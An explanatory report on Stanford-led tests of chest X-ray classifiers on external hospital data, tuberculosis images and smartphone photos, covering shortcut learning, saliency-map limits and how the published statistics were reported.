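# Pranav Rajpurkar's tests of chest X-ray AI on smartphone photos and data from other hospitals

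## Why high benchmark scores left the question of real-world use open (2017–2019)

Pranav Rajpurkar is a computer scientist who develops and tests artificial intelligence (AI) for medical images. He earned all his degrees at Stanford University, where the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng advised his doctorate. Harvard Medical School's *Pranav Rajpurkar* page lists him as Associate Professor of Biomedical Informatics. At Stanford he helped build some of the first chest X-ray models that scored about as well as radiologists. In 2020 he and his colleagues began testing such models, with no further training, on images unlike their training data: smartphone photos of X-rays, X-rays of tuberculosis patients and X-rays from another institution.

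Rajpurkar chose chest X-rays partly because they are so common, with about two billion taken each year. In *Dr. Pranav Rajpurkar on AI and Radiology* (2023), an episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he said Ng had taught him to choose problems by how many people they affect. There was also a shortage of people to read the X-rays. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) cited a World Health Organization estimate that two thirds of the world's population lacks access to radiology diagnostics.

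### What the models do and how researchers score them

A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and gives a probability for each finding on a fixed list. The models in this report are mostly convolutional neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that detect patterns in small areas of an image and combine them into a result for the whole. During training, software compares the network's output with the labels on many thousands of X-rays and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The trained model uses only the pixels, without the patient's history or earlier scans, and the image is usually shrunk first. CheXNet, for example, used images 224 pixels wide, while radiologists normally view them at more than 2,000.

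Five findings come up again and again:

- atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung;
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart;
- consolidation, where fluid, pus or other material fills the lung's air spaces, as in pneumonia;
- edema, a build-up of fluid in the lung tissue, often from heart failure;
- pleural effusion, fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a model's probability into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the model marks yes, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it marks no. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.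 Because the AUC depends only on ranking, a model can have a high AUC and still perform badly at the threshold a hospital uses.

All of these measures need a reference standard, meaning the labels that count as correct. A reference standard is hard to establish for chest X-rays because radiologists often disagree.

### Matching radiologists, and fixing the labels

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 further images from the same set for the test. Because there was no separate answer key, the team compared each of the five readers (the four radiologists and CheXNet) with each of the other four and averaged the results. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share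 of yes answers that are right). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.084, and one radiologist scored 0.442, higher than the model. The paper's claim that CheXNet exceeded "practicing radiologists" therefore applies to their average.

The labels in ChestX-ray14 were a weak point. A program had extracted them from written radiology reports, without anyone looking at the images. Such programs make mistakes with negation and uncertainty. For example, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) expresses uncertainty, but a simple rule that looks for the word "exclude" will label it negative. Models train on these errors, then score higher for reproducing them when the test set contains the same errors.

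*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems with a successor, CheXNeXt, which covered 14 findings. The researchers trained a group of networks on the original labels, used their predictions to add positive labels that the report-reading program had missed, and then trained new networks on the corrected set. Performance improved on 11 findings and worsened on three. For testing, three chest specialists labelled 420 NIH images, and their majority vote became the reference standard. Nine other radiologists, three of them still in training, read the same images for comparison.

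CheXNeXt did better than the nine radiologists on atelectasis (AUC 0.862 against 0.808) and showed no significant difference on ten findings. It did worse on cardiomegaly, hiatal hernia and emphysema, with a large gap on emphysema (0.704 against 0.911). The comparison is more convincing than CheXNet's because the specialists who set the reference standard were not among the radiologists being tested. Rajpurkar and his co-authors still listed the fact that every image came from a single institution as one of the study's main limitations.

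In January 2019 the group released its own data set, described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). It contained 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The group also wrote a new program that extracted 14 labels from the radiology reports and could mark a finding as "uncertain". On 1,000 Stanford reports, this program did far better than the one used to produce the NIH labels. For example, its F1 score for recognising that a report ruled out atelectasis was 0.833, against 0.526 for the older program. The comparison somewhat favoured Stanford's program, because its developers had designed it using reports from the same hospital.

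Even so, Irvin and his co-authors did not trust automatic labels for scoring, and for this reason they called the use of the NIH test set as a benchmark "problematic." Five radiologists read each of the 500 studies in CheXpert's test set, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. Three more radiologists provided the human comparison on the five findings listed above, which became the competition tasks. The Stanford model's AUC ranged from 0.85 for atelectasis to 0.97 for pleural effusion. It outperformed all three radiologists on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, and two of the three on consolidation, but all three outperformed it on atelectasis. When the three radiologists voted together, they did better than the model even on its three best findings. The team did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

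By early 2019, then, the answer key was much better. The test images, however, still came from the same hospital as the training images.

### What a model can learn from the wrong part of the image

Distribution shift, also called "data set shift" in medical papers, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can come from different patients, scanners or staff habits. The usual check is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. An ordinary held-out test set can expose a model that has memorised individual images, but it cannot replace external validation, because any quirk of the hospital will be present in both the training and test data, and a model that relies on the quirk will score well.

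Rajpurkar had run into the problem himself in January 2018. As he recalled in the interview with NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he and his colleagues had a set of programs that could train a model on almost any kind of medical image within a day or two. They trained one to detect blood clots in veins from ultrasound scans, and it reached an AUC of 0.95. They then checked a saliency map, which shows which image regions most influenced the model's output. The map highlighted the top right corner, where the ultrasound machine prints information about itself. The scans had come from two kinds of machine, one used in a screening clinic where almost nobody had a clot and the other in a setting where patients always did, so the model could predict clots from the printed text alone.

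The team cropped out the corner and retrained the model, and the AUC returned to 0.95. This time the map highlighted small X marks slightly to the left or right of the clots. The team could not explain the marks until they visited the hospital and spoke to the sonographers, the technicians who perform the scans. When sonographers find a clot, they measure it and mark it with two Xs. The model had learned to detect these Xs, so it would have been useless on a scan that no one had yet examined.

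Rajpurkar told this story from memory five years later, and his team had caught the model's mistake in time. The story is useful because the mistake was so ordinary. Both times the code was correct and the score was excellent, and radiologists were already involved in the project, but the team didn't know how the images came to look as they did. Rajpurkar concluded that "it's very important to understand the data generating process".

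One of the published CheXNeXt examples was similar. The model correctly reported a pneumothorax, but the saliency map highlighted the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, which a patient arriving in an emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax would not have.

### The 2018 test across three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this matters. It appeared in *PLOS Medicine* two weeks before CheXNeXt. The researchers rebuilt CheXNet and trained separate versions on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They then tested each version on new images from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana, which supplied no training data for pneumonia. The study used 158,323 X-rays. The AUCs for pneumonia were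 as follows.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a model's score on X-rays from where it was trained and its score on X-rays from another site. The score at the other site was significantly lower in three of them: the NIH model at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model at the NIH, and the combined model in Indiana. The other two comparisons, both in Indiana, showed no significant drop, but the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable one.

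Some of the losses are smaller than they first appear. The Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, but a model trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on those same images, so they were either harder to classify or had worse labels. The NIH model's drop at Mount Sinai is more troubling, because it scored 0.695 there, while the local model scored 0.802.

The combined model was no better than the single-hospital models when tested at either hospital separately, yet it did far better on images pooled from both, with an AUC of 0.931. This happened because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). In the pooled test set, roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and four in five of the other images came from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can therefore rank most pairs of images correctly without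 using any information about the lungs. Zech and his co-authors checked this by ranking patients by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, since its appearance varied by site. Cropping the corners, as Rajpurkar's team had done with the ultrasound scans, would not have solved the problem, because on average almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Using X-rays from only one hospital would not have solved it either. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the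 two groups of patients had different rates of pneumonia.

These findings showed that a pneumonia model could use the hospital's identity to make predictions. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on pooled images from the two and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because the number of patients and the overall rate of disease stayed the same.

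The researchers acknowledged that the study's three institutions labeled their images differently. Mount Sinai's method counted a case as positive even when a radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may reflect these labeling differences rather than a failure to read the images, but the researchers could not separate the causes without more detail on the patients. They also warned that an external score can be higher than an internal one, for instance when the outside test set contains only clear-cut cases. For these reasons, a single external result, good or bad, needs careful interpretation.

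### A competition whose models could run again

The CheXpert release came with a public competition, the CheXpert challenge, whose rules made a larger test possible. Teams submitted working code through CodaLab, an online platform for reproducible research, and the organisers ran it on 500 hidden test studies and posted the scores. In many other competitions, the organisers hand out the test images and entrants send back their answers. Rajpurkar had already had outside teams submit models for testing on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark he had created.

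Hiding the test set prevents teams from tuning their models to it and leaves the organisers with a collection of finished models. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) counted 94 submissions from universities and companies by November 2019. They explained that they could rerun a model by swapping the hidden Stanford images for any other set. This required no retraining and no involvement from the teams.

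The leaderboard ranked these models on images from the hospital that had supplied their training data, so it could not show whether they were fit for use elsewhere. Zech's study gave reason to doubt that they were, but it had tested only one network design on one disease, with labels taken from reports. Going into 2020, it was still unclear whether the leading CheXpert models would remain accurate on images unlike their training data when scored against better reference standards.

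## First tests on tuberculosis, phone photos and another hospital: CheXpedition and CheXphoto (2020)

CheXpedition, which Rajpurkar and colleagues published in February 2020, tested the ten highest-ranked models available on the CheXpert leaderboard in November 2019 on new images, without further training or adjustment (fine-tuning). Each model was an ensemble that combined the predictions of 8 to 32 separately trained networks. One leading model that autumn, from the Vietnamese company Vingroup, reached a mean AUC of 0.930 on the hidden Stanford test set (Pham, 2019).

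The researchers tested the ten models on X-rays of tuberculosis (TB) patients, on smartphone photos of the Stanford test images, and on X-rays from the NIH. Because they picked the best of 94 entries, their results may not hold for ordinary models.

### Tuberculosis without a tuberculosis label

TB was the leading cause of death from a single infectious agent, but it was so uncommon in American hospitals that the large American data sets did not label it. The ten models therefore had no output for TB. The researchers used each model's consolidation score instead, since consolidation is one of the most common signs of TB on a chest X-ray.

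They tested this on two public data sets. One came from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and had 662 X-rays, 336 of them showing signs of TB and 326 normal. The other came from the health department of Montgomery County in the United States and had 138 X-rays, 58 abnormal and 80 normal. The mean AUC was 0.851, and individual models ranged from 0.815 to 0.893. (A web summary by Stanford ML Group, the laboratory that ran the competition, mistakenly gives the two ends of that range as the averages for the two data sets.)

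Rajpurkar and his co-authors called this competitive with models built for TB, which is a generous reading of the figures they cite. One earlier model, trained partly on these two data sets, scored 0.811 on Montgomery and 0.900 on Shenzhen, about the same average as the CheXpert models. Another scored 0.870 and 0.990. It is still impressive that models with no TB training came close to any of them.

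The test was also easier than TB screening in practice. Nearly every X-ray in the two data sets showed either a normal chest or TB, so a model could do well just by separating abnormal lungs from normal ones. Clinics also see patients with pneumonia, heart failure or old scars, and the study did not measure whether the models could tell TB apart from these.

The researchers then used two linear regressions across the ten models to test how well a model's score on the Stanford images predicted its score on TB. The average AUC over all five tasks explained 78% of the variation in TB scores between models (R² = 0.78). The AUC on consolidation explained only about 1% (R² = 0.011), even though the models' consolidation output was used as the TB prediction. The researchers suggested that a network trained to do well on several tasks learns features that carry over better to unfamiliar images.

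Ten data points are weak evidence for that idea. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation puts the first R² between about 0.3 and 0.95 and the second between zero and nearly 0.5, so the two ranges overlap. The models' Stanford averages were also within a few hundredths of each other, so one unusual model can create or hide a trend. The researchers also compared the models' scores without varying how the models were trained. A simpler explanation is that average AUC reflects a general ability to spot an abnormal chest, which is what these two data sets test.

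### Photos of a computer monitor

For the photo test, a physician displayed the X-rays of the 500 test patients on an ordinary computer monitor and photographed them with an iPhone 7. The physician had five seconds per image, to imitate a busy clinic, and was told to hold the phone steady and centre the lungs. Some photos were slightly tilted, and some had glare or moiré, the false stripes a camera records when it photographs a screen.

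The models' mean AUC was 0.916 on the photos and 0.924 on the original images. Every model scored above 0.9 on the photos and within 0.01 of its score on the originals. Each photo has the same patient and labels as its digital original, so only the photography can explain a change in score.

The test conditions were favorable, though. One person took all the photos with one model of phone, and the X-rays were on a screen, whereas the clinics most likely to need this method use film. An average over five tasks can also be close to unchanged even when performance on one task falls more sharply. And if all of a model's probabilities fell by the same amount, its AUC would stay the same, but the model would miss disease at a fixed threshold. The researchers did not test whether the drop in performance was statistically significant. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) later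 found a significant drop on photos for all eight models they examined.

### X-rays from the NIH

The third set of images was the 420 NIH X-rays on which the group had tested CheXNeXt in 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues had sampled images at random, then added more showing the rarer findings until each of the 14 findings had at least 50 cases according to the original automatic labels. Disease is therefore much more common in the set than is usual in a hospital, so a larger share of a model's positive results would be false alarms in ordinary use.

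The ten models had a mean AUC of 0.897 on these images, lower than their 0.924 at Stanford. But the patients and the radiologists who set the reference standard were different, so harder images could explain the gap. A fairer comparison is with CheXNeXt, an NIH-trained model whose AUCs for the same five findings on the same 420 images average 0.882. The Stanford-trained models therefore did at least as well as the local one, unlike the NIH model that Zech and colleagues had tried at Mount Sinai. However, CheXNeXt was an older model trained on poorer labels, and a 2019 ensemble trained at the NIH on better labels might have beaten the Stanford-trained models.

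The researchers also compared the models with the nine radiologists who had read the images in 2018. For each finding, they set every model's threshold to match the radiologists' average specificity, then compared sensitivities.

| Finding | Specificity (both) | Radiologists' sensitivity | Models' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.806 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.924 | 0.485 | 0.617 |
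| Consolidation | 0.935 | 0.456 | 0.443 |
| Edema | 0.925 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.806 |

The models were more sensitive on four findings and slightly less sensitive on consolidation. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these numbers, and the differences on edema and consolidation are too small to be meaningful. The models were substantially more sensitive only on atelectasis and cardiomegaly.

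Averaging the radiologists' results also put them at a disadvantage. Two equally skilled radiologists can differ in how readily they report a disease, so that their results lie at different points on the same curve of sensitivity against specificity. Because the curve bulges upward, the average of the two points falls below it, and the "average radiologist" looks worse than either. In the CheXNeXt study, the group had avoided this by fitting a curve through all nine radiologists' results.

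A more practical problem is that the researchers needed the correct answers for the NIH images to find the matching thresholds. A hospital installing a model has no such answers unless it first labels a sample of its own X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on NIH images, set its thresholds there and kept them when they ran it on Stanford images. Its sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, so it missed almost every case, although its AUC at Stanford was still about 0.83. Their network was not one of the ten in CheXpedition, which were trained on Stanford images and tested on NIH images.

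All of this assumes that none of the ten models had trained on the NIH or TB images, which were public. Rajpurkar and his co-authors stated this assumption and checked it by confirming that every model's outputs matched the CheXpert list of findings, with no TB or NIH-specific labels. That rules out a model built to detect TB, but a team could have trained on NIH images for the findings that the NIH and CheXpert labels share, and the list of outputs would not show it.

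### What the saliency maps could show

The researchers looked at 73 of the 420 NIH images that the models had misjudged for consolidation. They used class activation maps (CAMs), a type of saliency map, and sorted the mistakes into four categories. An image could fall into more than one category, so the counts add up to 81.

| Type of mistake | Count |
|---|---|
| Missed consolidation, with the map highlighting the wrong place | 36 |
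| Missed consolidation, with the map highlighting the right place but the score too low | 29 |
| False alarm on something that looks like consolidation, such as severe edema or scarring | 13 |
| False alarm on something that does not look like consolidation | 3 |

Most of the errors were misses, typically of areas that were small or faint or that overlapped with other disease. The balance between misses and false alarms depends on the threshold, which the paper does not give for this analysis.

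The evidence does not support the much broader conclusion that Rajpurkar and his co-authors drew from the maps, that the model was "learning clinically relevant information in the chest x-rays and not confounders". They presented this as an answer to Zech's finding that models can exploit features specific to a particular hospital.

The first problem with the maps is that the researchers made them all with Stanford's own baseline, which is not one of the ten models they tested. On the leaderboard in Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?*, the baseline has an AUC of 0.907, behind dozens of entries from 2019. Different networks can reach similar scores by using different clues, so a map from one network is weak evidence of what the others use.

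The choice of images was also a problem, because the categories cover only wrong answers on one finding. A shortcut is most dangerous when it produces right answers, as the printed text and the X marks did in Rajpurkar's ultrasound project. Even among the wrong answers, the map highlighted the edge of the heart and the chest wall in three cases for no apparent medical reason.

There is also a limit built into the method. In its last layers, a typical network of this kind divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many features appears in each cell. A CAM multiplies each feature's strength by its weight for the finding in question and adds up the results, cell by cell. If *M(u,v)* is the value of the map in one cell, *N* is the number of cells and *b* is a constant, then the network's raw score for the finding is

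score = *b* + (1/*N*) × the sum of *M(u,v)* over all cells.

Chapagai and colleagues pointed out that the map is therefore the score itself, spread out over the image. It shows where the evidence for a decision lies, but it doesn't provide an independent check on whether the decision is right. It is also blurry, because software stretches a small grid to cover the full X-ray.

Rajpurkar was the corresponding author of *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), which measured how well saliency maps locate disease. Radiologists outlined ten findings on the CheXpert test images. The study compared those outlines with maps from seven saliency methods and with outlines drawn by a second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM, the type used in CheXpedition, was the best method overall, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6%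 worse than the second group's. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

The results varied widely by finding. The maps did best on consolidation, with 56.1% more overlap than the radiologists achieved, which lends some support to the error analysis in CheXpedition. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map was in the right place only 35.7% of the time.

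Saporta and colleagues explained that when a saliency map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, a researcher cannot tell from the map alone whether the model used the wrong part or the saliency method failed to show that it used the right one. They concluded that "we should not rely on saliency methods to evaluate model localization". CheXpedition had used saliency methods for that purpose.

Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether maps can expose mistakes at a new hospital. They trained two models on NIH images and ran them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, making 303,768 decisions with each model. For every decision they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, which would separate true findings from false alarms if sensible-looking maps went with correct decisions. For the convolutional network, this measure had an AUC of 0.484 at the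 NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better in all three places, with AUCs between 0.607 and 0.685. False alarms usually came with maps that looked as reasonable as those of correct findings. The study used only one summary of each map and had no radiologists judge them, so an expert might still notice things the measure missed.

The best evidence in CheXpedition against hospital-specific shortcuts is the ten models' average score of 0.897 on the NIH images. A model that depended heavily on Stanford's markers or machines should have done badly on images without them. But the score cannot rule out shortcuts that work at both hospitals, such as relying on the tubes and lines that very sick patients have.

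### How the group built CheXphoto

The photo test in CheXpedition used a small private set of images. In July 2020 the group released a much larger collection for others to use, and revised the paper that December. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) lists Nick Phillips, Rajpurkar and Mark Sabini as equal contributors.

They worked with photos because much of the developing world still uses X-ray film, which a computer program cannot read directly. Doctors there already photograph films with their phones and send the pictures to specialists by email or WhatsApp, and earlier research had found that such photos can be as good for diagnosis as the films. If a model could read the same photos, a clinic could use it with a phone instead of installing a digital X-ray system.

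For the main training set, the group took one photo of each of 10,507 X-rays from 3,000 patients in the CheXpert training data. Taking that many by hand would have been slow, so the team put a Nokia 6.1 phone on a tripod in front of a monitor and wrote an app to run it. The computer displayed an X-ray and sent its number to the phone. If the number was exactly one higher than the last, the phone took the picture, saved the details in the file name and signaled the computer to display the next X-ray. Otherwise the process stopped, because one skipped image would have attached the wrong diagnosis to every photo after it.

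After every 250 to 500 photos, the team moved to another room, switched the lights, opened or closed the blinds, shifted the tripod, turned the phone, or swapped a matte screen finish for a glossy one. A physician also photographed a random selection of the same X-rays with a handheld iPhone 8, taking 1,000 photos and varying the angle and distance each time.

Phillips and colleagues then made artificial versions of all 10,507 X-rays by altering the digital files:

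- To imitate different exposures, they raised contrast by a factor of about 1.1 or lowered it to about 0.83, and did the same with brightness.
- For glare, they placed a soft white spot at a random position.
- For moiré, they laid warped, half-transparent lines over the image.
- For tilt, they moved each corner towards the centre by up to 5%.

A physician checked that the altered images were still good enough for diagnosis. Artificial changes are easy to make and repeat, and a researcher can apply them one at a time to find out which hurts a model's performance most. But they only cover the distortions that the team thought of, and a 5% shift of the corners is small compared with the distortion in a photo taken quickly from one side.

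To check models during development, the team photographed the 234 X-rays of the CheXpert validation set with a third phone. They also included 200 photos of real film on a light box, 40 for each of the five findings. Of these films, 119 came from MIMIC-CXR, a public data set from a Boston hospital, and 81 came from VinBrain, a Vietnamese company. The final test set consists of iPhone 8 photos of all 668 X-rays in the CheXpert test set. The team kept these photos private and ran submitted models on them through CodaLab, as in the original challenge.

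### Film turned out to be harder than screens

The CheXphoto paper reports no model results, so it does not show how much accuracy drops on photos or whether training on them helps. The competition that followed provided some answers. According to Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXphoto?*, the organisers scored each entry on the monitor photos and on 250 withheld photos of film from Vietnamese hospitals. All 20 entries on the leaderboard did worse on film, by 0.04 to 0.25 in AUC. The winner scored 0.850 on film and 0.89 on the monitor photos.

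One ensemble from June 2020 appears under the same name on both the CheXpert and CheXphoto leaderboards. Its AUC was 0.918 on the original digital images and 0.91 on photos of a monitor, much like the models in CheXpedition, but only 0.742 on photos of film. This suggests that CheXpedition's small loss of 0.008 was real for strong models but is weak evidence of how they would perform in the clinics the method is meant for. The film photos also came from different patients in a different country, so film itself may not explain the whole gap.

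Weaker models lost accuracy even on photos of a monitor. In *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (2022), Chong, Wang and colleagues tested a single network trained only on digital images. It scored 0.887 on the digital test set, 0.710 on the monitor photos and 0.599 on photos of film. They then trained a second network to estimate the camera's angle and straighten each photo before the first network read it, which raised the scores to 0.880 on the monitor photos and 0.802 on film. The camera's angle therefore explained nearly all of the loss on monitor photos. On film, straightening recovered most of the loss, but the score remained well below the one on digital images.

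## The photo and hospital tests measured against radiologists: CheXternal and later photo studies (2020 onward)

CheXpedition had reported its photo results as one average over ten models and five findings, with no significance test and no comparison with radiologists. CheXphotogenic (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, November 2020) separately tested the eight highest-ranked models available on the CheXpert leaderboard in November 2019, using the 668 photos in the CheXphoto test set. In April 2021 Rajpurkar and colleagues published a longer version, CheXternal, which added the 420 NIH X-rays.

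### Scoring yes-or-no decisions

To score models and radiologists in the same way, the researchers turned the models' probabilities into yes-or-no answers and used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It combines the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect reader scores 1 and a reader who guesses scores about 0.

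The MCC depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and 100 of 500 patients are ill. The reader finds 80 of the ill patients, misses 20, clears 360 healthy patients and raises 40 false alarms, which gives an MCC of about 0.66. If only 20 of the 500 are ill, the same reader finds 16, misses 4, clears 432 and raises 48 false alarms. The MCC falls to about 0.41, although the reader's skill hasn't changed.

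Raw scores from two hospitals are hard to compare because one set of images may be harder or include fewer ill patients. CheXternal therefore compared the models with radiologists on the same images. Such differences should change the radiologists' score too, so the gap between models and radiologists is more informative than either score alone.

The correction is only approximate. If a second reader has the same specificity of 0.9 but a sensitivity of 0.7, the first reader's lead is about 0.08 when 100 of the 500 patients are ill and about 0.05 when 20 are. The researchers also did not say how they set the thresholds that turned probabilities into answers.

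### The loss on photos

The table gives the MCCs in CheXternal, averaged over the eight models. As in the original CheXpert test, the comparison is with three radiologists.

| Finding | Models on original X-rays | Models on photos | Radiologists on original X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Atelectasis | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
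| Consolidation | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.359 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.566 |
| Published average | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.568 |

All eight models did significantly worse on the photos, by 0.036 on average (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.048). Most of the loss came from cardiomegaly, where five models dropped significantly, and pleural effusion, where four did. The average changes on the other three findings were too small to distinguish from chance.

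Three of the eight models scored significantly below the radiologists on the photos, and the other five showed no significant difference. Seven were significantly worse on pleural effusion, but only about half of that gap came from using photos. For this condition, the models were already 0.050 behind the radiologists on the original X-rays and fell another 0.049 on the photos. On cardiomegaly, two models were significantly better than the radiologists and two were significantly worse, so a clinic's results would depend heavily on which model it chose.

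Rajpurkar and colleagues overstated their results when they described the models' performance on photos as "largely equivalent" to that of radiologists. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two things are equal, and some of the intervals are wide. On consolidation, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a lead of 0.056 for the models to a lead of 0.124 for the radiologists. In the CheXternal table, the models' average on photos is also significantly lower than the radiologists', by 0.035 (0.009 to 0.065).

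The radiologists had an advantage because they read the original X-rays rather than the photos. This comparison makes sense if the alternative to the model is a radiologist at a proper workstation. But a clinic that now sends photos to a specialist over WhatsApp needs to know how well the specialist reads the photos, which the study did not measure.

### How "similar" became "significant"

In CheXpedition, Rajpurkar and colleagues had called the models' performance on photos "similar" to their performance on the originals. CheXternal's results were nearly the same, with AUCs for the five findings averaging about 0.925 on the originals and 0.917 on the photos, compared with 0.924 and 0.916 in CheXpedition. The average loss of 0.008 is small, but the AUC losses on pleural effusion, edema and cardiomegaly were all statistically significant. Even a small loss can be significant because each photo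 shows the same patient as its original, so differences between patients largely cancel out.

The published averages make the loss look larger. CheXphotogenic reports an average AUC of 0.871 on the originals and 0.856 on the photos, and CheXternal repeats the first figure. Both are lower than the AUC for any single finding, which is impossible for an ordinary average, so the researchers must have calculated them another way. They may have pooled the answers for all five findings before scoring them, but they did not explain their method.

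The published MCC averages differ from simple averages of the five findings in CheXternal, which are 0.547 on the originals and 0.519 on the photos. With simple averages, the models lose 0.028 on photos instead of the published 0.036, and the radiologists' lead over them on photos is about 0.01 instead of 0.035.

CheXphotogenic's text gives the average drop as 0.036, but its table gives 0.029, from 0.588 to 0.560. In the same table, the models on photos trail the radiologists by 0.009, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.042, so the difference is not significant. The models lost some accuracy on photos in every version, but the versions differ on whether the loss left the average model measurably worse than a radiologist.

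### The same models on NIH X-rays

The hospital test asked whether models trained at Stanford would keep up with radiologists on images from the NIH. CheXternal gives these MCCs:

| Finding | Models, Stanford | Radiologists, Stanford | Models, NIH | Radiologists, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.618 |
| Atelectasis | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
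| Consolidation | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.551 | 0.455 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Published average | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.537 |

The models matched the radiologists at Stanford and outperformed them at the NIH by 0.041 (0.010 to 0.072). No model was significantly worse than the NIH radiologists on average, and five were significantly better.

The cardiomegaly results show why the researchers compared the models with radiologists. Both scored lower on the NIH images than on Stanford's, the models falling from 0.643 to 0.517 and the radiologists from 0.566 to 0.492. The researchers suggested that the NIH images were harder, which would account for 0.074 of the models' 0.126 drop. Without the radiologists' scores, the whole drop would look like a failure to generalize. The models' lead over the radiologists also shrank, from a significant 0.077 to a nonsignificant 0.025.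 Some of the drop may therefore reflect a failure to generalize, although the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the smaller lead.

On consolidation, the models' score rose from 0.336 to 0.551. The models had not changed, so the rise must come from the images, the labels or the share of patients with the disease. The radiologists' score rose by less than half as much. If comparison with radiologists had fully corrected for the differences between the two image sets, the two scores should have risen by more similar amounts.

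One possible reason is that different radiologists read the two sets. The three at Stanford were all board-certified, while the nine who had read the NIH images in 2018 included three still in training. If the readers of the NIH images were less accurate, the models would look better on that set. The NIH set was also enriched with disease, which tends to raise the MCC and can widen the gap between two readers, as in the earlier example. Having the same radiologists read both sets would have removed the first problem.

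Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that their result differed from that of Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia model had done worse at other hospitals. They suggested that larger and better data sets might explain the improvement. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the studies differ in other ways. Zech's team used a single network and labels taken from reports, while CheXternal used ensembles from the top of a leaderboard and labels from radiologists.

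The researchers acknowledged that the study was retrospective. They ran the models on stored images, and no doctor used the output to treat anyone. The study measured only accuracy, so their conclusion that the models "produced clinically useful diagnostic performance" goes further than the evidence.

### Teaching models to cope with phones

In *Interpretation of smartphone-captured radiographs utilizing a deep learning-based approach* (2020), Le, Nguyen and colleagues made an early attempt to build a system for photos, using a series of networks trained on CheXphoto. The system located the X-ray in the photo and cropped to it, but its AUC on monitor photos was only 0.684, according to Chong and colleagues.

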